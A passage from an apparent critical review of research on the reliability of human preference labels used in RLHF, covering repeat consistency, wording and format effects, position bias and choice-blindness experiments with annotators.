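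Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, and that the two scores differed by 23.7 points on average across all candidate pairs. These figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same pairs. If 80% of pairs differ by less than 15 points and the overall average is 23.7, the inconsistent 20% must differ by almost 60 points on average, but the ones examined closely differed by 35. The median and the average probably come from a much larger pool, since an appendix counts 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent.

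Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves, because the search matched prompts and not answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer. In the other 71, someone had given different scores to different answers, which is not a contradiction. The larger pool probably has the same problem. Its inconsistency rate is 54.8% for identical prompts and 54.0% when the search also includes loosely similar prompts. If most of the pairs had involved the same answer, we would expect people to score identical prompts more consistently.

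The 15-point threshold is also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If those shifts follow a bell curve around zero, about a third will exceed the threshold however carefully people answer.

The better evidence is 44 pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same but the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories, which they propose as a general taxonomy of annotation responses.

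| Category | What the score reflects | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view on the matter | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a polite greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
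| Genuine preference | A real view, though here an unsettled one | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

In their account, non-attitudes and artefacts carry no information about a person's values, constructed preferences carry some, and genuine preferences carry the most. The categories are useful because a developer might want to treat them differently, for instance by making the task clearer if it produces artefacts. Constructed preferences may still be worth learning from.

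The 57% in the table is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases selected because their scores conflicted, not among all annotations. To calculate how often repeated items got conflicting scores, we would need to know how many identical items people scored consistently. The 44 cases could be anywhere from 7% of the repeats, if every consistent pair among the original 683 was an identical item, to 100%, if none was. Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes or constructed preferences are among consistent responses.

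The sorting also depended heavily on the researchers' own sense of what people could care about. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 over subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this pattern as evidence that the taxonomy captures meaningful distinctions, but it largely follows from how they sorted the cases, because a main reason for calling a case a non-attitude was that they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about such content. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

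The greeting's different scores could have other explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, and the researchers did not match the earlier conversation or the other answers the person was scoring. A polite "Hi there!" might deserve 100 beside a rude reply and 50 beside a more helpful one. If people used the scale to compare the answers in front of them, they could give the same words different scores without changing their minds. This explanation is less convincing for a score of 10, or for the correct answer about burying a geocache that one person scored 89 and then 15.

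A shift in scores also doesn't necessarily change which answer an annotator prefers. Someone who scores every answer 30 points lower when tired still ranks them in the same order, and RLHF trains on that order.

The cases provide even less evidence about the value-laden judgments that most concern Ghafouri and colleagues. Only four of the 44 were value-laden, while 26 were generic exchanges or factual questions, probably because people type "Hello" more than once but rarely ask a moral question twice in the same words. PRISM shows that people sometimes score the same text very differently, but not how often they do so or whether they do so on questions that matter to them.

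### Steadier judgments of similarity

Annotators can be much more consistent than this when they describe texts. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate on a five-point scale how similar two chatbot answers were, first overall and later for meaning and form separately. After what the researchers call a substantial delay, the annotators rated some pairs again with the two answers in the opposite order. Out of 24 repeats of each kind of rating, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

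This result isn't directly comparable with the 68%, because the two measures treat small changes differently. On the preference scale, moving one point from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure, while a one-point move in the similarity study counts as near agreement. Strong preferences allow a fairer comparison, because someone who first says "much better" has to move at least two points before they stop favouring that answer. This happened in 12 of 46 cases, while none of the 72 similarity ratings moved that far.

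This is only suggestive, because the samples are small and the people were different. But it fits the idea that instability comes partly from the preference itself and not only from careless reading. An annotator can check whether two answers both use bullet points by looking at them again, but a second look may not settle whether they would rather receive the personalised answer, because that depends on what they want. The results also match one of the predictions of the constructed-preference view, based on the betting experiments, that people will sometimes abandon choices they felt strongly about. However, these participants seemed somewhat more reliable when they felt strongly, unlike the students in those experiments.

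In Qiu and colleagues' data, annotators also agreed with themselves more often than with each other. When the same annotator rated a pair twice, the two ratings were always within one point of each other. Ratings from two different annotators were that close 78% of the time for overall similarity, 82% for meaning and 84% for form. This fits better with each person having their own fairly steady reading of a pair than with everybody sharing the same scores and varying around them. It is less clear whether the same holds for preferences, because each participant in the personalisation study judged their own questions, so there are no other people's choices to compare with theirs.

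### Why averages hold steady when single labels don't

Some datasets have very reproducible overall results, which could be a reason to doubt that any of this matters. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer an advertisement to appear in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and placed an advert at the start of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. Twelve annotators compared these versions two at a time and could call a tie. The researchers then scored each position using a Bradley-Terry model that accounted for ties and presentation order.

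To check whether the scores were reproducible, they measured split-half reliability. They randomly divided the conversations into two halves, fitted the model to each half separately, and correlated the two sets of four scores. They applied a standard correction for each half containing only half the data, and repeated the procedure 100 times. For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 when the adverts carried a "Sponsored" label and 0.966 when they didn't.

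Individual labels on the same data were much harder to predict. Across all six questions annotators answered, Ai and colleagues' best model, trained on some of the labels, correctly predicted 50.5% of the rest when the adverts were marked as sponsored and 55.8% when they weren't. Random guessing among A, B and a tie would be right a third of the time. The low accuracy could be due to noisy labels or to the model's limitations. Split-half reliability can be high even when individual labels are very noisy.

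Two halves of the data can agree on which advert position is better even when individual labels are unreliable. Suppose that annotators really prefer a late advert to one at the start in 70% of conversations, and that 20% of their labels flip at random. The late advert will then win 62% of the recorded comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12. Each half of the data contains 129 comparisons of these two positions, which is enough for the late advert to come out ahead in that half more than 99% of the time.

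The reliability of a single judgment and the reliability of an average are separate quantities. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven readers chose between texts in 60 pairs, distinguishes the two and defines the second as the share of variance in the average that reflects real differences between pairs rather than noise from readers. Averaging over readers helps, as averaging over survey questions does, because independent errors partly cancel out. If a single reader's reliability were 0.2 and readers' errors were independent, the average of seven readers would have a reliability of 0.64.

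The split-half figure doesn't show that the same people would make the same choices again. Ai and colleagues divided the conversations, not the annotators, so all twelve annotators could contribute to both halves. If most of them habitually chose whichever version let them reach the answer soonest, that habit would appear in both halves and raise the correlation, just as a shared preference would. The test also concerns four broad positions, averaged over hundreds of conversations, and there is no reason to think that a verdict on a single pair would be nearly as stable.

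Averaging could also help with a particular pair if the project collected several labels for it from the same person. With a uniform flip rate of 20%, the majority of three independent labels would be wrong 10% of the time and the majority of five 6%. In the coin-toss version of the same data, extra labels would not help, because the person has no preference on 64% of the pairs and already labels the rest correctly. As with Converse's voters, a third round of answers would not show which version was true. Over four rounds, people would choose the same side every time on 41% of pairs with a uniform flip rate and on 44% in the coin-toss version. Because this difference is so small, a project would need thousands of repeated pairs to tell people who waver around a real preference from people who have one on some pairs and none on the others.

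## Does the way a comparison is presented change the answer?

Annotators who reliably repeat their choices may still violate procedure invariance by answering differently when a project rewords the question, asks for ratings instead of choices, or swaps the positions of the two answers on the screen.

Some changes in presentation matter much more to RLHF than others. If a change lowers all of an annotator's scores equally, the preference labels stay the same, but if it leads the annotator to pick B instead of A, the label is reversed.

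### A driving game with known values

When two groups of people choose differently, they may want different things, or they may be expressing the same wants differently. Researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know exactly what each group wanted. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by teaching all participants the same scoring rules for a driving game.

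The player steers a van around a grid. Each move loses a point, each coin earns one, and brick roads and roadblocks take away extra points. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. After learning these rules by playing, participants compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and taught every group the same point values. Any difference between the groups' choices should therefore come from how people turned points into choices rather than from what they valued.

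People can compare two paths in more than one way. Suppose the destination is six squares ahead on plain road, and coins lie on the two squares behind the van. One path backs over both coins and onto a plain square, for a net loss of 1 point. Another drives three squares towards the destination and loses 3 points. Backing up gives the better score so far, but driving forward is the better decision because the best final score still possible is two points higher. Most RLHF methods for sequences of actions assume that people judge by the score so far. A rival model assumes that they judge by regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best available play.

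Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one standard or the other by displaying the relevant figures beside each path, training people to apply a standard, or changing only the wording of the question. The table shows whether each group's choices fitted the intended standard better than a control group's. A result with p < 0.01 would occur less than one time in a hundred if the intervention had no effect.

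| Intervention | Intended standard | People (changed group / control) | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | Score so far | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Displaying the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Score so far | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | Score so far | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
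| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None |
| Rewording the question | Score so far | 9 / 9 | Small (p < 0.05) |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant |
| Rewording, in a game with chance events | Expected final score | 10 / 10 | Not significant |
| Rewording, in a game with chance events | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significant |

Displaying the figures worked even though the researchers never told participants to use them. A real project couldn't do this, because a developer who already knew the value of every answer wouldn't need annotators. But the result shows that people with the same goals will choose differently depending on which facts they see.

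The training was much more forceful. Participants learned to calculate either regret or the score so far, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named that measure, such as which path had the highest score so far. Afterwards they rated how often they had agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for people trained on regret but only 4.2 for those trained on the score so far, so the second group followed a rule they agreed with only about half the time. Training can therefore make labels more consistent while making them a worse guide to what annotators think.

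More predictable labels didn't always help the learning algorithm either. People trained to judge by the score so far made choices that fitted that standard better, but the reward functions learned from their choices produced good driving less often than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to recover the true rewards from such choices under the score-so-far model.

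The effect disappeared when people trained on regret moved to a new game with a spaceship. They reported more trouble concentrating than the people trained on the score so far, and the researchers suspect fatigue. The control group's choices in the new game were also already close to the regret standard, which left little room for improvement.

Rewording the question is the easiest of these changes to make in an annotation project, and it had the weakest effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made people slightly more likely to choose based on the score so far, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

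The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked some participants which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider where each path had left the van. The answers didn't shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly towards regret. Participants had apparently not understood the question as the researchers intended.

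Even the small effect of rewording is uncertain. In the main rewording experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups but removed 33 of the 60 for poor comprehension or inattention, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. The statistical test also compares individual labels, which treats hundreds of choices by nine people per group as if they were independent.

These results don't clearly violate procedure invariance, because a path's immediate outcome and the quality of the decision behind it are different things. The problem is more that the control question is vague, so each person has to decide what "prefer" covers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between these standards. The difference would return in longer conversations. If a reply to the headache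 question only asks whether the user has a fever or a stiff neck, its immediate outcome is poor because it gives no advice, but it may be the best decision. An annotator asked which reply is more helpful could reasonably judge it by either standard.

### Ratings that contradict choices

The betting experiments showed that people can choose one option and put a higher price on the other. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for a similar conflict in judgments of chatbot answers. They collected ratings of single answers on a scale of 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They then checked whether people chose the higher-rated answer.

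People's ratings and choices gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons. Most of these differences were a tie in one format and a preference in the other, which happened in 45% of all comparisons. We would expect this from a coarse scale, since someone who gives two good answers a 6 may still slightly prefer one. The two formats favored opposite answers in 14.2% of comparisons. This figure would have been about 20% if ratings and choices had been unrelated but each format had still favored each answer and produced ties as often as it did.

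Among comparisons where both formats yielded a preference, the preferences matched 66% of the time. Whether that is low depends on whether the same person gave both labels. It would be unremarkable for two different people, since one annotator's choices in the same data matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. It would be less impressive for one person answering twice. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68% of the time, or about 83% if many of the apparent failures to repeat a choice were really ties.

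It isn't clear whether the same annotators gave both the ratings and the choices. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as coming from the same annotators. But Bansal and colleagues, discussing one example, refer to "the annotators responsible for rankings", which suggests that different people gave the ratings. Without knowing this, or having people repeat each format as a baseline, we can't tell how many of the conflicts came from the change of format.

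The betting experiments ruled out random error because nearly all the reversals went in the same direction. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the two directions were almost equally common, at 7.8% and 6.4%. A systematic effect is still possible, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels. A better test would sort the pairs by some feature, such as which answer contained more detail, and check whether that feature affected ratings and choices differently.

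Bansal and colleagues suggest that it does, but their account of how is inconsistent. Their summary says that people gave higher ratings to dense answers but favored accuracy when choosing directly between answers. In one of their examples, however, people chose the denser answer and found the other dull, while the denser answer was marked down for its density in the ratings. Ratings and choices tended to conflict when the answers were similar in quality, which is where a random utility model predicts reversals.

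Format can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers from a language model, a method called best-of-N selection, and compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the language model won 33.9% of comparisons without selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people judged by rating, the reward model trained on ratings produced the larger gain over the original language model, 5.0 points compared with 4.3.

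On 553 test prompts, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The change of format therefore removed the difference between the two versions rather than reversing their order. A developer who had collected only ratings would have concluded that the choice of training labels hardly mattered.

Zhao and colleagues controlled the comparison much more carefully, though with Chinese paintings instead of text. They recruited 15 experts, five for each of three types of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and artistic conception, and compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's ratings and pairwise comparisons into separate rankings and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. The average was 0.795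 for rankings from pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from ratings. Pairwise comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

Each expert made far more comparisons than ratings, which provided more data, but the researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equalised. They attribute this to experts using the scale differently, since one expert's 4 may be another's 3. That can't be the whole explanation, because shifting all of an expert's scores by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. The lower agreement between ratings must come from something that changes the order, such as ties on a five-point scale or standards that drift as an expert works through the paintings.

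This is good evidence that direct choices can reveal a shared ordering better than ratings can. The agreement figures compare different experts, so they don't show that the two formats conflict within one person. The result also may not apply to text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) mentions work by Dsouza and Kovatchev that found ratings and preferences about equally reliable.

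### Two requests to tamper with a reactor

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, to test the effect of wording. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. In 281 cases, the same person had rated both prompts in a pair, and in 47 of these (16.7%) the two scores differed by more than 30 points.

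In the most striking example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person scored two prompts about a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. The first requested steps for overriding the reactor's boron controls to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second requested a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. They take this as a sign of a constructed preference, in which the person responded to the technical wording rather than the danger it described.

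A score of 0 for disabling a reactor's shutdown system is hard to defend however the prompt is read, but the two prompts are not quite equivalent. Rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms sounds like sabotage, but maximising power output could be the aim of a reckless operator. On average, people scored the first prompt 79.6 and the second 64.7. The wording may have swayed them, or they may have seen a real difference in intent.

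The other pairs are more doubtful. In one pair, both prompts are about finding weaknesses in a commercial app, but only one says the researcher will not exploit them. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared two prompts about self-injury, they counted a similar statement of good intent as a meaningful difference that should lower the harm score. By that reasoning, the app prompts shouldn't be equivalent. In the remaining pair, one prompt asks about the degrees held by senior executives at Goldman Sachs and the other asks about the education of its chief executive. These are plainly different questions, yet people scored them most consistently, with both averaging 6.2 out of 100, probably because neither seems harmful.

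| Pair | Average scores | Gaps of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Large gaps were nearly as common for the app prompts as for the reactor prompts, but the two app prompts had almost the same average score. Some annotators must have scored one version much higher while others did the opposite, and the differences cancelled out. This could be ordinary variation from one rating to the next. No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so we can't subtract that variation from the 16.7%. Only the reactor pair shows a large shift in one direction, which is better evidence that the wording mattered, if one accepts that the two prompts make the same request.

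These results also show changes in scores rather than reversed choices. A lower score for the reworded reactor prompt would change a ranking only if another prompt's score fell between the original and reworded scores. Ghafouri and colleagues came closer to testing for reversals with four pairs in which they thought one prompt was clearly worse. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The paired prompts differed in content as well as wording, so these reversals could reflect inattention or an unusual view of harm as much as sensitivity to phrasing.

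They also surveyed 15 people, who scored two pairs of reworded prompts. The average score shifted significantly for one pair but not the other. With so few people and prompts, the survey adds little to the larger dataset.

### Left, right and the end of the answer

Annotators comparing different answers seem to have no overall bias toward one side, unlike the shoppers who strongly favored the far-right pair of identical stockings. De Langis and colleagues had 300 people judge which of two chatbot answers was more helpful. They collected three judgments for each of 1,000 pairs and placed the answers on the left or right at random. People chose the two sides about equally often (p = 0.593). With nearly 3,000 choices, that p-value corresponds to a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%.

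This makes a substantial overall bias toward one side unlikely, at least for this task. But it can't rule out individual habits, because people who favor the left would cancel out people who favor the right. It also doesn't show that each person would make the same choice if the answers swapped sides. A direct test would show the same person the same pair in both orders, and compare how often the choice changes with how often it changes when the pair is repeated in the same order.

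Randomising the sides also limits the harm from such habits. If an annotator often picks the left-hand answer without much thought, those picks will be split about evenly between the two answers over many labels, as random picks would be. The habit would do more damage if a project always put one model's answers on the left.

Where information appears within an answer could matter more. De Langis and colleagues recorded what people read by blurring the text and having them reveal it by moving the mouse. People skipped words more often towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they later rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected answer and 15.6 of the chosen one.

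If the long headache answer gives the unsafe painkiller dose in its last paragraph, an annotator who decides after two sympathetic paragraphs may never see it. Moving that sentence to the top could then reverse the choice, even though the answer would contain the same information. De Langis and colleagues didn't test this, and their results don't show that skipping causes mistakes. Annotators may stop reading an answer because they already have good reason to reject it. Pairs of annotators who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed.

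Reading speed is similarly hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that time pressure encourages snap judgments. In de Langis and colleagues' data, annotators who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word). Difficult pairs probably take longer to read and also divide people more, so this difference doesn't mean that hurrying would improve agreement. To test the effect of time pressure, a study would need to give some annotators a deadline and others none, on the same pairs.

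Surface features of the answers might also influence annotators. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length or variety of vocabulary between the answers annotators chose and those they rejected. In the pairs that de Langis and colleagues took from an existing Anthropic dataset, the answers originally chosen averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130. Annotators may have preferred longer answers for their length, or the longer answers may have contained more useful information. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary the length while keeping the information the same.

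### Answering as a user or as a teacher

An annotator's choice may depend on how they think it will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool on people who believed their responses would train an AI system. These people often responded differently as a result, and sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow.

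An annotator who personally prefers a short answer about a headache might still choose one that urges the user to see a doctor, because an AI will give the same advice to strangers whose symptoms it can't check. If they were told that nobody would train on the answer, they might choose the short one. The label would reverse, but both choices could express stable views, one about how an AI should behave and the other about what the annotator likes. Being swayed by an answer's position on the screen is different, because position gives no reason to favor an answer.

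The view about how an AI should behave may be more useful to a developer. Ouyang and colleagues instead asked labelers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. If the instructions don't specify a role, the recorded label doesn't show whether the annotator answered as a user, as a teacher or on someone else's behalf. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, which found that annotators have considerable freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often apply them differently. They conclude that RLHF judgments are better treated as survey measurements than as observations of stable underlying preferences.

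## Do people and AI judges notice when their choice is swapped?

Researchers can also change what a person appears to have chosen after the person has chosen it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

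People objected immediately to 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Even counting every suspicion they mentioned in interviews afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. They were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces looked less alike. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they did for choices that had not been swapped. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

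Some explanations fit only the face the person had been handed. One person had picked a blonde woman but, when handed a picture of a dark-haired woman, gave her dark hair as the reason. Other explanations fit only the original choice. Someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Researchers can use a swap to show that a particular explanation is wrong, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of shoppers to show that explanations were wrong.

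People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale email monitoring by the state should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. People read the altered statements aloud, heard the experimenter summarize their supposed position, and explained that position.

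Participants corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. They corrected more of the reversals when their ratings were further from the midpoint, but even among ratings of 1 or 9, they missed 31%. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey during a Swedish election campaign in which participants detected no more than 22% of the altered replies.

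### Attitudes a week later

If people kept their original view and merely overlooked the swap, the swap should not change their later attitudes. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of the marks to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out where each mark was. The others also had to explain why they held that view. Participants corrected about half of the altered marks.

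The researchers asked about the same issues again a few minutes later and after about a week, and revealed the trick only at the end. Attitudes shifted towards the false answers in both groups, but considerably more among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

These shifts fit the idea that people construct preferences from whatever considerations come to mind, because explaining a position makes people think of arguments for it. If an experimenter can create a view that is still detectable a week later, then giving the same answer twice, a week apart, doesn't show that the view existed before the first answer. Annotators who have to justify every label might repeat their labels more reliably partly because they justified them.

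The after-effects of a swap vary between studies. Strandberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more likely to choose a face after an experimenter had falsely told them that they had chosen it before. They also report that in a face-swapping study by Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the change in preference was gone a week later. The altered survey in Sweden shifted people's voting intentions, but an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift. People in the Argentine study were also less confident about the altered answers than the unaltered ones, even when they didn't report an alteration, so they seem to have registered the swap in some way.

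### Noticing without objecting

All of these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Someone might notice the wrong photograph but explain choosing it anyway, because they assume the mistake was theirs or don't want to accuse the experimenter. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out. Hall and colleagues argued that people who had secretly noticed would not act so surprised when they learned about the trick.

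In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people notice swaps without saying so. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs. In eight of 30 rounds, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds while a camera measured the person's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

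People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped. The gap between objecting and later identifying was largest for the first swap, which 10 of the 41 people objected to at the time and 31 later identified. People's pupils also widened more for swapped photographs than for correct ones, whether or not they objected.

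The later identifications don't prove that people noticed at the time. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees a pair again could work out the swap only then, by reasoning that they would have chosen the left photograph but remember explaining the right one. Wider pupils could also reflect surprise or effort without awareness. The most convincing evidence that people noticed during the task is that 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed selections before the researchers told them anything. Of the ten who had never objected during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the picture on the screen.

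A second experiment used black-and-white faces, much as the original study did. People later identified 29% of the swaps they had let pass, against a false-alarm rate of about 9%. The researchers combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps, but that figure averages two very different results. Many people who seem blind to a swap of distinctive photographs probably notice it and don't say so. With unfamiliar faces, much of the blindness may be real, or people may have forgotten which face they picked.

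### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

Wu (2026) applied the method to RLHF in *Aligning to Illusions*, a preprint from March. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each of them saw 20 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two possible chatbot answers side by side, and picked the better answer. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected.

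Two language models then read each justification without seeing the other's verdict. They counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Criticising it didn't count. By this standard, people detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants detected none.

Further language models sorted the justifications by which answer their content came from, and Wu checked the results by hand.

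| Category | What the justification draws on | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The person says the answer is the wrong one | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall | The answer the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that the displayed answer lacked |
| Accepted | The swapped answer on the page | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", which only the displayed answer had |
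| Generic | Neither answer in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the Accepted cases, the user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer's "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness.

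Cases like this are the clearest evidence of people defending a choice they hadn't made, but they account for about a fifth of the swaps. Among people who didn't object, justifications that drew on one answer in particular matched the original answer more often than the swapped one, by 69 to 42. Wu interprets the Recall cases as implicit memory in people who can't identify the swap. A simpler explanation is that some of these people never read the page. They had just read both answers and picked one, so they could write their reasons without looking at the answers again. In the moral survey, by contrast, people had to read each altered statement aloud.

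Generic justifications are harder to interpret. An annotator who wrote "Good response. I like it" could have missed the swap, noticed it and not cared, or wanted to finish the task.

### What the 91% measures

In Wu's study, participants failed to notice 91% of swapped preferences. They had made their choices before the swap, and an RLHF project would train on those original choices, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong or unreliable. Someone could make the same 20 choices every time they were asked and still miss all four swaps.

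Wu argues that, for RLHF, people who miss a swap and people who notice it but say nothing "produce the same corrupted training signal". That would be true if a project replaced the original label with the swapped one whenever the person failed to correct it. Ordinary annotation involves no swap, so its labels can't be corrupted this way. Participants in the experiment also weren't asked to compare the same pair twice, and Wu leaves test-retest stability for future work.

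The result is better evidence about whether people can report and defend their choices. A project might ask annotators to confirm their labels on a review page, or treat a fluent justification as a sign of a considered choice. If a software error reversed some labels before the review, Wu's data suggest that many annotators would approve them. Length and timing also did not distinguish justifications of undetected swaps from justifications of real choices, so neither would help a project find the errors.

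Missed swaps are also weak, indirect evidence about the preferences themselves. In both the moral survey and the pupil experiments, people were more likely to object when they felt strongly or were confident, so a high rate of missed swaps suggests that many of the choices didn't matter much to the people making them. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a typical score gap of about 0.7, at which an annotator picks the better-scored answer about two times in three. Someone with a preference that weak has little reason to object to a swap.

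The study's materials made the swaps harder to notice. The answers were 50 to 500 characters long, and the two in a pair had to differ in at least a little over a tenth of their characters. Most pairs probably differed much more, but short answers to the same question still tend to have similar content. The justification page showed only one answer, without an A or B label. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to notice.

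Politeness may also have kept some participants from objecting. There was no experimenter in the room, but participants needed an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier jobs, which could discourage them from arguing with a client's web page. In a questionnaire after the task, nine of the 39 people who had never objected described the swap. With the 11 who had objected at least once, 20 of the 50 showed some awareness of it. Wu's conclusion that people can be aware of a swap without objecting seems right, and it means that the 9% is a lower bound on the share of swaps people noticed.

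The small sample is a lesser problem. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for missed swaps, but calculates it as if the 200 swaps were independent, although each person contributed four. Of the participants, 78% never objected, with an interval of about 65% to 87%. More participants would narrow these intervals, but the share of swaps noticed is unlikely to rise from 9% to a majority under the same conditions. The rate for trained annotators working with longer answers and both options in view is less certain.

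### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

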